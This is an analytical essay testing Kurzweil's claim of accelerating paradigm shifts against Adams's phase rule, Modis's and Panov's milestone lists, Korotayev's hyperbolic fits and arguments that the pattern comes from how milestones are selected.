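# Are technological paradigms getting shorter? The claim of accelerating change and the evidence

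## What is claimed, and what would have to be measured?

Accelerating change is the hypothesis that technology develops faster the more of it there already is, so that major innovations arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Versions of the idea go back at least to the first decade of the twentieth century. The best-known version today is the "law of accelerating returns" of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer. He uses it to forecast a "Singularity" before the middle of the twenty-first century, a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly changes human life. Historians and economists also study the pace of technological change, usually in narrower terms, such as how many years a new appliance takes to reach most homes, or how long an industry keeps one design before adopting another.

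Much of Kurzweil's law is too broad to check, but it includes one specific claim. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, wrote that the "paradigm shift rate" was doubling roughly every ten years, so the time between shifts was halving over the same period. By a paradigm he meant a method or approach to solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit to make computers more powerful. A paradigm shift is a fundamental change of approach, which he said happens when the old method has exhausted its potential. Kurzweil (2005) repeated the halving claim in *The Singularity Is Near*, and in both works he concluded from it that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the speed of the year 2000.

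### Twenty thousand years

A "year of progress" is the amount of technological change that one calendar year brings at the rate of the year 2000. If that rate doubles every decade, then *t* years after 2000 it is 2^(t/10) times its starting value, which is twice after ten years, four times after twenty, and 1,024 times after a hundred. The century's total progress is the sum of these rates over all hundred years.

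How one takes the sum matters. The quick way is to go decade by decade and credit each decade with the speed it reaches at its end. The first decade then counts for 20 years of progress, the second for 40, the third for 80, and so on up to 10,240 for the last, which makes 20,460 in all. The same count yields another of Kurzweil's figures, that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years: 60 years of progress by 2020, and the missing 40 in five more years at eight times the old speed. But a speed that doubles over a decade does not jump to its final value on the decade's first day. With smooth doubling the sum becomes an integral,

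(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,760 years,

and the first hundred years of progress take about 30 calendar years. Someone who credited each decade with its opening speed would get less again.

| Way of counting | Progress 2000–2100, in years | Calendar years for the first 100 | Progress 1900–2000, in years | Calendar years for the next 20, and for the 20 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decade at its closing speed | 20,460 | 25 | 20 | 10, then 5 |
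| Smooth doubling | 14,760 | 30 | 14 | 12.5, then 6.6 |
| Each decade at its opening speed | 10,230 | 34 | 10 | 15, then 7.5 |
| Kurzweil's figures | 20,000 | 25 | 20 (25 in 2001) | 14, then 7 |

Most of Kurzweil's numbers fit the first row, including those in Long Now's *Escape velocity*, a summary of one of his lectures. The summary gives 10,000 years of change for the next 90 years and 20,000 for the next 100, and the closing-speed count gives 10,220 and 20,460. The fourteen and seven years in the 2005 book do not fit that row and are nearer the third, so no single method gives all his figures.

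The endnotes of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* do not contain the sum behind the book's 20,000-year figure. The note attached to the figure only refers to two notes on the following chapter, where Kurzweil measures the paradigm shift rate by the number of years a new communications technology took to reach a quarter of the US population. The telephone took 35 years, radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. He concludes that this adoption time is currently halving every nine years, and that eleven such halvings in a century will raise the rate to about 2,000 times its value in 2000. That is the rate at the end of the century, not the total for the century. Smooth doubling every nine years would give a total of some 28,700 years, so the notes do not confirm the decade count.

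The nine-year halving time for adoption depends on one pair of inventions, the mobile phone and the Web. By Kurzweil's reckoning, adoption time fell by 7.4 percent a year between the two, which is a halving every nine years. Over the whole 94 years from radio to the Web, it fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year, a rate at which halving takes more than four decades.

The addition error is not very important. Fifteen thousand years of progress in a century would be about as astonishing as twenty thousand, and the ratio between the twenty-first century and the twentieth is roughly a thousand whichever row of the table one uses. The doubling time is a bigger worry because everything else follows from it. The notes support it with data on how quickly Americans adopted telephones and websites, which is different from the time between one technical approach and the next.

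### Fourteen years, then seven

In the book, Kurzweil says that the progress of the twentieth century equals about twenty years of progress at the speed of 2000, and that the same amount will next take fourteen years, then seven. The historian Michael Bess raises an objection that is half right in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an appendix to one of his own books. He continues the series to 3.5 years, 1.75, 0.87 and so on. After fifteen steps, about 27 years from the start, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into roughly eight hours. Bess finds this absurd and attributes it to the nature of exponential trends.

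The series is absurd, and it describes hyperbolic rather than exponential growth. The sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 and so on never passes 28, so infinitely many portions of progress, each worth twenty years, would fit in before 2028. The speed of progress would be inversely proportional to the time left before that date, doubling whenever half the remaining time had gone. Plotted against the calendar, this speed is a hyperbola. It reaches infinity at a finite date, which exponential growth never does.

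In Kurzweil's version of the halving claim, the speed of progress doubles every decade, whereas Bess has it double each time a portion of progress is complete. The two are hard to tell apart at first. If speed doubles smoothly every ten years, successive portions of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting speed, take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 calendar years. The second portion takes nearly half as long as the first, but as portions get shorter, more of them fit into a decade, so each is only a little shorter than the one before. The fifteenth takes about eleven months and ends around 2044. Portions shrink to eight hours in about 2144.

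Kurzweil is partly to blame for the confusion. He gave only the first two terms of the series, which happen to be in the ratio two to one. In the same chapter, he explains the word "singularity" with a graph of y = 1/x, a hyperbola, but also says that growth rates will stay finite and only seem vertical to human observers.

Bess's second argument, which does not depend on the series, is that real exponential processes end. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, doubles repeatedly within microseconds, then stops because it has used up the fissile material or blown it apart. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology but not for technology as a whole. He argues that a new approach takes over when an old one reaches its limit, and he expects no ultimate physical limit to constrain progress this century. They therefore disagree about whether replacements keep arriving on schedule, which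 is a question about the historical record.

### What should have happened by now

From 2000 to 2026 there is room for 2.6 halvings, and 2^2.6 is slightly more than six. If the claim is right, and if it is about how long technical approaches last, then lifetimes in 2026 should be about one sixth of what they were in 2000. An approach of a kind that used to hold its place for twelve years should now hold it for two. (Bess's hyperbola would put the figure at one fourteenth, with two years left before infinity.)

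A fall to one sixth is the lenient prediction, because it assumes only one halving per decade. Kurzweil added in 2001 that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially. If so, the halvings should have come faster and lifetimes should be even shorter.

Kurzweil needs that addition to account for the past. The same essay says that a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and only a few years by 2001. Going from 150 years to three takes between five and six halvings in a thousand years, or about one every 180 years. A halving every decade must therefore be recent. If it had held throughout the twentieth century, a three-year gap in 2000 would imply a gap of about 3,000 years in 1900, which is implausible for a period that had just produced the telephone and the electric light. Yet the figure of twenty years of progress for the whole twentieth century matches a steady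 ten-year doubling since 1900, on the closing-speed count. Kurzweil never says exactly when the ten-year halving began. If it continued, the three-year gap would shrink to about a day by 2100.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

The idea of a timetable for accelerating history is older than the computer. On 1 January 1909 the American historian Henry Adams finished "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams took the word "phase" from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, and treated human thought as a current that passes from phase to phase under growing pressure. In his Religious Phase, people explained the world by occult powers. He dated the Mechanical Phase, that of Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, from 1600 to 1900. The dynamo and the new physics of electromagnetism then opened an Electric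 Phase.

Adams borrowed the "law of squares" from electricity and assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of that in the phase before, so that each phase lasts the square root of its predecessor's length in years. The Mechanical Phase had lasted 300 years, so the Religious Phase must have lasted 300 squared, or 90,000. The Electric Phase would last the square root of 300, which Adams gives as about seventeen and a half years (it is 17.3), and end in 1917. An "Ethereal Phase" of about four years would follow and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

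Adams also offered a later date, about 2025, which he reached by keeping the start of the Mechanical Phase at 1600 but moving its end a century later, to 2000. A Mechanical Phase of 400 years gives an Electric Phase of 20 years and an Ethereal Phase of about four and a half, so the sequence ends in the middle of 2024. Adams called the difference to the last term negligible. That is true of the last phase's length, but the final date moves by a century because it depends almost entirely on the year chosen for the end of the Mechanical Phase. Adams himself thought a physicist might end that phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use. Thought would then have reached its limit in about 1890, nineteen years before he wrote.

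A deeper fault in the law is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would have given the Electric Phase five years instead of the seventeen Adams got by counting in years. The series also never ends. Repeated square roots of a number greater than one approach one, so the four-year phase would be followed by phases of about two years, a year and five months, a year and two months, and then endless phases of about a year each. Adams stopped at the fourth phase. He could claim to have observed the length of only one phase, and he acknowledged that finding a proper formula was a job for physicists.

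Adams estimated that the power at society's disposal, in horsepower, calories, volts or any other scientific measure, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800, having "doubled ten times over". That is one doubling per decade, the same rate Kurzweil proposed a century later. But Adams applied this rate to the amount of power in use. He used the square root for the length of his phases, and he did not treat one as a measure of the other.

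In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann said that the ever-accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity". His colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported the remark in a 1958 tribute. In Ulam's account, von Neumann gave no timetable. Kurzweil cites the remark as a forerunner.

### Paradigms and their lifetimes

Adams's phases were forms of thought, one lasting thousands of years and another only four. Testing claims about how long paradigms last requires a more precise definition of a paradigm. Innovation researchers still use the one that the economist Giovanni Dosi gave in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). Dosi adapted the term from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for the shared framework within which scientists solve their ordinary puzzles. A technological paradigm is a pattern for solving a selected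 set of technical problems, based on selected scientific principles, materials and techniques. Engineers who share it agree on which problems are worth attacking and what counts as an improvement. The path of normal improvement within a paradigm is a technological trajectory. For example, the integrated circuit is a paradigm, and the long run of smaller and cheaper transistors is its trajectory.

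Dosi's theory does not predict how long a technological paradigm will last, so it is compatible with lifetimes that shrink, lengthen or do neither. The STEPS Centre's *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, a short summary of Dosi's 1982 paper, explains that economic and institutional forces directly influence which paradigm is selected and promoted, that their outcome is not fixed in advance, and that Dosi offers no mathematical model to predict it.

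A single technology often follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast rise and a levelling off. In Kurzweil's law, a successor begins its own rise as each paradigm flattens, and the chain of curves taken together keeps climbing. He illustrates this with five successive kinds of computing hardware. The vertical axis of an S-curve can show either performance, such as calculations per second for a thousand dollars, or adoption, the share of households or firms that use the technology. A product can reach nearly every home while its performance is still rising steeply.

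The lifetime of a paradigm is the time from when it becomes dominant until another displaces it. Displacement may not coincide with levelling off, because a mature technology can stay dominant for decades if nothing better turns up, and one that is still improving can lose its place to a rival that improves faster.

### Four quantities under one name

In 2001 Kurzweil described the paradigm shift rate as the overall rate of technical progress, and he also treats the two as the same in *The Singularity*, a talk published by the online magazine Edge. On his chart of historical milestones, "paradigm-shift time" is the number of years between one major event and the next. In the endnotes, it is the time a technology takes to reach a quarter of Americans. None of these is the length of time a paradigm stays dominant, which is how most readers will understand "paradigm shifts are getting faster."

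The four quantities to measure are the gap between milestones, the speed of adoption, the rate of improvement, and the time in dominance. The World Wide Web illustrates the differences between them. Kurzweil's chart places it fourteen years after the previous milestone, the personal computer. According to his notes, it appeared in 1991 and took seven years to reach a quarter of the US population, while the computing power a given sum could buy was doubling about every year. In 2026 the Web is 35 years old and still in place.

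The four figures can vary separately. The mobile phone came between the personal computer and the Web, and Kurzweil includes it in his list of adoption times but leaves it off the chart. Adding it would split the fourteen-year gap into two shorter ones without changing anything about the Web. If American telephone companies had charged heavily for every minute online and the Web had needed twenty years to reach a quarter of the population, the gap would still be fourteen years. If chips had improved at half the speed, pages would have loaded more slowly, but the Web could still have reached the same people by the same year. If a rival had displaced the Web in 2005, its time in dominance would have been less than half what it already is, but the other three figures, all settled before 2000, would be the same.

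The four may well influence one another, but not always in the direction the halving claim needs. Fast improvement can keep an incumbent technology dominant, since a challenger has to match performance that keeps rising. On Kurzweil's figures, computer speed per unit of cost doubled every two years between 1950 and 1966 and every year by 2001. The integrated circuit dates from about 1958 and remained the approach in use while improvement sped up.

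The gap between milestones and the time in dominance are the easiest pair to confuse, because within one field they can be identical. If each kind of computing hardware directly replaces the last, the time between shifts is also the lifetime of each kind. Across all of technology, the two measures differ. If a new approach takes over in each of ten fields every thirty years, a shift happens somewhere in the economy every three years on average. If the number of fields grows to sixty, a shift happens every six months. The gap has then fallen to a sixth, as the halving claim requires for 2000 to 2026, but every paradigm still lasts thirty years.

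### Grain, and technologies that have not died yet

Even when we have chosen the right quantity to measure, a count of lifetimes can go wrong in two ways. The first is in how finely we divide the history. Electronic digital computing began in the 1940s and has lasted some eighty years. Computers built from integrated circuits have been around for about sixty. A single generation of chips lasts about two years, going by Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 24 months. All three descriptions fit the same machines, so one can truthfully say that a computing paradigm lasts eighty, sixty or two years.

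None of these answers is wrong, but a fair comparison has to keep to one level of detail throughout. A historian who lists "stone tools" for the distant past, "the steam engine" for the eighteenth century and "the smartphone" for the twenty-first will find that each entry lasts less time than the one before, because the entries have become narrower. This mistake is easy to make because people know the recent past in more detail than the remote past. Kurzweil uses "paradigm shift" for the move from biology to technology, for the appearance of new body plans in the Cambrian explosion some 500 million years ago, and for the successive ways of building a calculator.

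The second trap is what statisticians call right-censoring. A technology still in use has no final lifetime yet, only a minimum one, its age so far. If a researcher counts only technologies that have fallen out of use, the recent ones will look short-lived, because any recent technology that lasts longer is still in use and so isn't counted.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two new technologies have appeared every year since 1900, one lasting ten years and the other sixty, so that the average lifetime is always 35 years. In 2026 a researcher calculates the average lifetime of the technologies that have ended. For those that appeared before 1966, the sample includes both kinds, and the average is 35 years. For those that appeared after 1966, the average is ten years, because every sixty-year technology is still in use and is therefore left out. The researcher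 concludes that lifetimes have fallen by more than two thirds, although they have not changed.

Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they solve it by counting them as having "survived at least this long". The halving claim can be tested the same way, before every current technology has been replaced. Suppose approaches that became dominant in 2000 typically lasted twelve years. If the claim is right, those that became dominant in 2015 should typically have lasted a little over four. One that is still dominant in 2026 has already lasted eleven, so it counts against the claim even though nobody knows when its dominance will end.

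## Have the great milestones of history come at ever shorter intervals?

Kurzweil's main evidence for acceleration over the very long run is a chart in *The Singularity Is Near* called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a major event in the history of life or technology, with its horizontal position showing how many years ago it happened and its height showing how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. The earliest shift, which Kurzweil (2006) described as the evolution of cells and of DNA and RNA, took billions of years, while only fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web. The points between them lie close to a straight diagonal line.

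A diagonal on such a chart means the gap after an event is always about the same fraction of the event's age, here roughly half. After an event two million years ago, the next came about a million years later, and after an event 200 years ago, the next came about 100 years later.

*Countdown to Singularity*, a reference list on Kurzweil's website, gives the chart's sources, which range from studies of fossil microbes to the Computer History Museum's timeline. It does not give the dates of the events, so the chart is hard to check. But three pages later in the book, Kurzweil plotted a second list of events in the same way. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled that list and published every date.

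### Two lists of turning points

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, gathered 302 dates from thirteen sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer drew up on request. Modis sorted the dates into bins that grow longer further back in time, found clusters, and took the centre of each as one "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, or 27 without the Big Bang. The table shows twelve of them, dated in years before 2000. The last column comes from a formula that a later author fitted to the whole list.

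| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life on Earth | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 490 million |
| First primates, extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 26.6 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
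| Modern humans, earliest burials | 105,700 | 69,900 | 51,500 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| The wheel, writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity, the car | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | not known in 2002 | 17 |

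The labels are less consistent than the dates. One version of the list puts agriculture at 19,200 years ago, while another puts it at 11,000 and has "techniques for starting fire" at 19,200. There is also little outside evidence for the most recent milestones. Of the twelve sources other than Modis's own list, only Sagan's reached into the twentieth century.

In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov was making a similar list without knowing of Modis's. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) lists nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life four billion years ago to the information revolution of 1950. Some match Modis's milestones, such as the beginnings of agriculture, but many do not. Panov's list omits Modis's entries for the first flowering plants, the first orangutans and the differentiation of human DNA types. Panov conceded that no exact method exists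 for choosing such events and offered the list as a hypothesis.

Panov then noticed that the phases between revolutions shrink by a roughly constant factor. The first three lasted about 2.5 billion, 930 million and 335 million years. Over the whole list, each phase is on average 2.67 times shorter than the one before. As in the series that Michael Bess derived from Kurzweil's fourteen years and seven, such lengths add up to a finite total, so the sequence has to run out at some date. In Panov's notation, revolution number *n* happens at

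t\* − T/αⁿ,

where α is the shrinking factor, T is the length of the whole process and t\* is the date on which the revolutions converge. Panov's best estimate of t\* was 2004, give or take fifteen years.

### A hyperbola with its pole in 2029

The most thorough analysis of the two lists came from Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, began by turning each gap upside down. If the next milestone is a hundred years away, the rate is one hundredth of a milestone per year. This is Kurzweil's "paradigm shift rate" in the milestone sense, and Kurzweil had never plotted it. Korotayev then looked for the power law that best fits the rates, leaving the date of the pole, the point at which the rate becomes infinite, for the fit to settle. For Modis's list the result was

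rate in year *t* = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*).

The exponent on the time remaining was 1.003, so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped it. For Panov's list, the exponent was 1.01, the numerator 1.886 and the pole 2027. Both fits had an R² of 0.999, meaning that each formula accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

The expected gap in any year is the time left before 2029 divided by 2.054. In 1829, with 200 years left, the expected gap was 97 years, or about one great shift per century. In the year 29 it was about a thousand years. In 2026, with three years left, it is about a year and a half, and it reaches zero in 2029.

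Kurzweil has always called this kind of growth exponential, but Korotayev's curve is a hyperbola, on which the rate doubles whenever half the remaining time has gone. The doubling that began in 1829 took a hundred years, the next took fifty, until 1979, and the one after that took twenty-five, until 2004. The slope of an exponential is proportional to the rate itself, but the slope of this curve is proportional to the square of the rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the acceleration. Kurzweil's own book contains evidence against exponential growth, in a second version of the Countdown chart that has a logarithmic scale for the gaps and an ordinary scale for time. Exponential change would make a straight line on this chart, but the points make a curve that plunges at the end.

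Even if one accepts every date in the list in Kurzweil's book, the gap between milestones does not halve steadily every decade. On the curve that best fits the list, the gap halves in ten years only once, between 2009 and 2019. Halving takes longer before then and less time afterwards.

The hyperbola does explain Kurzweil's forecast that two equal portions of progress would take 14 years and then 7, which steady doubling cannot produce. At the rate in Korotayev's formula, they would take about 14.5 years and then 7.25. The match may be chance, because the same formula gives 43 years of progress for the twentieth century, while Kurzweil's figure is 20. But it does mean that Bess's runaway series is close to the pattern in the milestone lists.

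An R² of 0.999 overstates how precisely the formula fits Modis's list. The gaps range from six billion years down to 45 years, so errors of some tens of percent barely lower R². Over the 26 gaps, the formula is typically off by about a fifth. Its worst miss is the gap after the first stone tools, which lasted 50% longer than the formula predicts. The fit is still good for one equation covering ten billion years.

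The date of the pole is less certain than the shape of the curve. Moving the pole by twenty years makes no visible difference to a gap of thousands of years, so only the last few entries can determine the date. Panov put the pole at 2004 and Korotayev put it at 2027, using nearly the same list. Their methods differed, and Korotayev also took one entry from a Russian version of Panov's list, the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, to mark the end of the phase that began in 1950. Without an entry like this, that phase has no length and the fit loses its most recent point.

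Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both lists, including the choice of events and their dates. He changed his mind because two people who shared no sources had produced almost the same curve. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, the entries correspond only weakly, yet the overall pattern is the same. This is a fair argument against the idea that one author's taste created the pattern, but a weaker one against a bias that both authors could share, such as a tendency to remember more of the recent past.

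The acceleration also does not extend back to the Big Bang. On Modis's dates, 5.5 billion years passed between the Big Bang and the Milky Way, less than the six billion between the Milky Way and life on Earth. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, treats the universe's first few billion years as a separate pattern, in which development slowed down.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

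Taken literally, the formula implies that infinitely many milestones will arrive before 2029. Korotayev does not take it literally, mainly because of what happened to an earlier formula of exactly the same form.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an equation for the population of the world in the journal *Science*. They found that between the years 1 and 1958 the population had been inversely proportional to the time left before a date late in 2026. Their best estimate of the date was 2026.87, which is 13 November, and they called the article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". In Korotayev's rounded version, the population in millions is

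215,000 / (2027 − *t*).

For 1970 the formula gives 3.8 billion, close to the actual figure of 3.7 billion. From the early 1970s the population grew more slowly than the formula predicts, because birth rates fell as countries grew richer. A growth pattern that had held for many centuries ended within a few years of its discovery. For 2000 the formula gives eight billion people, when there were about six billion, and for 2026 it gives 215 billion, when there are a little over eight billion. The predicted doomsday date passed last month.

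Korotayev concludes that a pole of this kind means the old pattern cannot go on much longer. He reads the dates 2027 and 2029 as a sign of a turning point, after which the pace of change slows. He thinks the slowing began some decades before the pole, as it did with population growth, where he estimates the turn came in 1973.

The two formulas may be causally linked. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin, who found that in the human part of Panov's list, the population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 from one revolution to the next. The phases shortened by about the same factor. One explanation is that more people means more inventors, so revolutions arrive at a rate proportional to population. If so, milestones should have stopped following their hyperbola when population stopped following its own. But the two factors are based on only a few revolutions and on rough estimates of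 ancient populations, so they are weak evidence for the link.

### What Modis expected, and when

Modis made forecasts from the list in 2002, long enough ago that they can now be checked. The method requires a measure of how much each milestone changed the world. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brought multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 are equally important. The amount of change is then the inverse of the time until the next milestone. Modis called this quantity complexity, and Korotayev later called it the rate.

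He fitted two curves to it, with the number of the milestone (first, second, third and so on) on the horizontal axis instead of the date. One was an exponential, on which each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before and so is followed by a gap 2.13 times shorter. This "exponential" is a hyperbola much like Korotayev's when plotted against the calendar. The curve predicted successive gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all the change that could ever happen would be over within 26 years.

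The other curve was bell-shaped, tracing the slope of an S-curve, and peaked around 1990. After the peak, the gaps between milestones grow again, starting with 38, 45, 69 and 124 years, and roughly mirror the past. The bell curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the first curve, but a statistician would not have rejected either. The two differed visibly only at the last data point. Modis preferred the bell curve partly because the alternative seemed absurd to him.

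The choice of list also affects where the peak falls. When Modis applied the method to thirteen evolutionary transitions from a book by Richard Coren, the peak fell at about 1860. He considered this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how few events Coren had. But a difference of 130 years is large when the question is whether change is speeding up or slowing down in the present century.

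The 2002 paper counted its forecasts from 2000 and expected the next milestone on the bell curve around 2038. Later papers counted from the Internet milestone of 1995, which moves that date to 2033. With the same 1995 start, the exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008 or 2009, 2015 and 2018.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) found no candidate for the first of these. He argued that a real one would have been obvious, since people had recognised the significance of the Internet as it spread and that of nuclear energy even earlier. In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he looked back at all three dates and again found nothing. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) still found none of the five new milestones that the exponential had predicted by then, the last two for 2020 and 2021.

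Modis both made the forecast and judged which events counted, and he had argued against the exponential from the start. Someone who believes in acceleration could nominate the smartphone or gene editing. But the prediction was for events on the scale of electricity or nuclear energy, at intervals of six years, then three, then less than two. Even a generous judge would have had trouble finding five such events between 2009 and 2021.

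### Artificial intelligence as milestone fourteen

The bell curve's forecast soon failed too, but it was too late rather than too early. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as a new milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than the curve had predicted. The new gap is 28 years, somewhat closer to the bell curve's 38 than to the exponential's 13. Korotayev's hyperbola gives 17 years, and this error is larger than any in the data behind the formula, though not by much. The next gap will be a harder test, because with AI dated to 2023, the formula predicts the following milestone in less than three years.

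For the 2025 paper, Modis rebuilt the list. He dropped everything before the domestication of fire and wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, two of whom suggested additions. He also included 25 milestones that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. He derived fourteen milestones from 128 dates. A new bell curve fitted to them peaks between the Internet and AI and puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. The peak has moved forward by about two decades since 2002 and is still close to the time of writing.

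Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, gives dates for all fourteen, from which one can work out the latest gaps:

- 103 years from the industrial revolution (1800) to modern physics and electricity (1903)
- 46 years from there to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor (1949)
- 46 years from there to the Internet (1995)
- 28 years from there to AI (2023)

The gaps have shrunk, but far more slowly than the claim that they halve every decade implies. The gap that began in 1949 lasted 46 years. At that rate of halving, the gap that began in 1995 would have lasted about two years, but it lasted 28. That is a little over a quarter of the length of the gap that began in 1800, or about one halving per century. The two middle gaps were equal, so the intervals did not shorten during the decades that produced the computer industry.

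If the ten-year halving began only with the Internet, the 28-year gap of 1995 should have shrunk to four years by 2023, and another milestone on the scale of the Internet or AI should come in about 2027. Modis's bell curve predicts none until about 2050.

Modis's papers also differ on how AI compares with the Internet. The 2025 paper calls the two comparable in importance in its abstract, but says in its discussion that AI adds slightly more complexity. In the 2026 paper, AI's impact is "forecasted to exceed that of the Internet". These rankings follow from the forecast date of the next milestone, not from a judgement about the technologies. A milestone's complexity is one divided by the number of years until the next milestone, so the Internet scores 1/28, or 0.0357, and AI, dated 2023, scores higher only if the next milestone comes less than 28 years later. The 2025 paper has two fits.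 The first uses all 128 dates, puts the next milestone in 2052 and gives AI 0.0350, just below the Internet. The second uses only the 56 dates of events that appear more than once, puts the next milestone in 2050 and gives AI 0.0363, just above the Internet. The 2026 paper keeps only the second fit.

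## Does the pattern come from how the milestones were chosen?

Someone listing milestones today may cover the whole sixteenth century with "the Reformation" but give radio, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the Internet an entry each. If every list-maker does this, milestones will cluster near the present even if the pace of change never varied. The hyperbolas that fit Modis's and Panov's lists would then reflect how people remember history more than how fast it moved.

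### Twenty-seven events that never happened

De Vries, in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a post on the blog Deep Freeze 9, put this objection into mathematical form. Suppose a list has to reach back billions of years and still include something from living memory. On an ordinary timeline where ten billion years take up ten metres, the five thousand years since the invention of writing take up five thousandths of a millimetre, too little to show separate events. So the list-maker uses a logarithmic timeline, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago are equally spaced, and spreads the events evenly along it.

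Equal distances on a logarithmic scale are equal ratios, so each event is a fixed number of times older than the next. Call that number *k*. The gap after an event is its own age minus the age of the next one:

gap = age − age/*k* = age × (1 − 1/*k*).

The gap is therefore always the same fraction of the age, which is exactly what a diagonal line on Kurzweil's chart means.

Modis's list, without the Big Bang, has 27 milestones between 10 billion and 5 years ago. Replace them with 27 invented events, evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale. There are 26 steps, so

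*k* = (10,000,000,000 / 5)^(1/26) ≈ 2.28.

Each gap is then 56% of the event's age, and the rate, which is one divided by the gap, is 1.78 divided by the age. Korotayev's formula for the real list is 2.054 divided by the number of years from the event to 2029. For events more than a few centuries old, counting to 2000 or to 2029 makes little difference, so the two formulas differ only in the numerator. The invented list contains no historical data, but it still produces a hyperbola, with its pole at the date the list was written.

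The match is worst for the last half-century. The invented events fall 5, 11, 26, 59 and 135 years before 2000, while Modis lists nothing between the discoveries of around 1950 and the Internet, 5 years before 2000. This shortage of recent milestones helps push the pole of the fitted curve out to 2029. A list-maker who thinks the last few decades are too recent to judge would produce the same shift, and so would a real acceleration towards 2029.

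### Why R² comes out near one

Korotayev's fits have an R² of 0.999, but almost any list of this kind would score nearly as high. The age and the gap are calculated from the same dates, so they cannot vary independently. The gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age, so a medieval invention cannot be followed by a gap of a million years. Both quantities also range over about nine powers of ten, so ordinary errors have little effect on the fit. In *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), a post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Timothy B. Lee pointed out that doubling or halving a value on such a logarithmic chart barely moves the point. If the axis covers ten powers of ten, doubling a value moves the point by 3% of the axis.

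R² would typically be about 0.97 even if the 27 invented events fell on the logarithmic timeline at random instead of evenly. With even spacing and errors of about a fifth, it would be close to 0.999. De Vries fitted a straight line to Modis's data on ordinary scales, where the few oldest events determine the result, and got an R² of only 0.7.

A list of 27 events spaced evenly in ordinary time would have one every 385 million years, and all of human history would fall in the last gap. The diagonal appears only because the list-maker chose to include both the first cells and the Internet.

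### History as seen from 1525

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a convergence of his own and then cast doubt on it. His paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes and matches each power of two to a major chapter of the history books. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the ancient Greeks at 32, the first steam engines of the industrial revolution at 4, and the personal computer and the Web at one half. He allowed each date an error of not much more than ten percent, but some entries need nearly twice that. The entry for eight lifetimes, the year 1400, covers both the Mongol Empire of the thirteenth century and the Reformation of 1517.

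Schmidhuber then asked whether such lists reflect the way people store memories. Perhaps individuals and whole societies give the same amount of space to each stretch of the past, with every stretch twice as long as the one after it. The period from four to eight lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from two to four. This is the same as de Vries's even spacing. Schmidhuber also mentioned faster forgetting, in which the space for everything older than *n* years shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. Gaps would then grow with the square of the age, and neither Modis's list nor Panov's shows that.

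To illustrate the problem, Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525. Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years (48 + 24 + 12 + ...), and history would converge in 1540.

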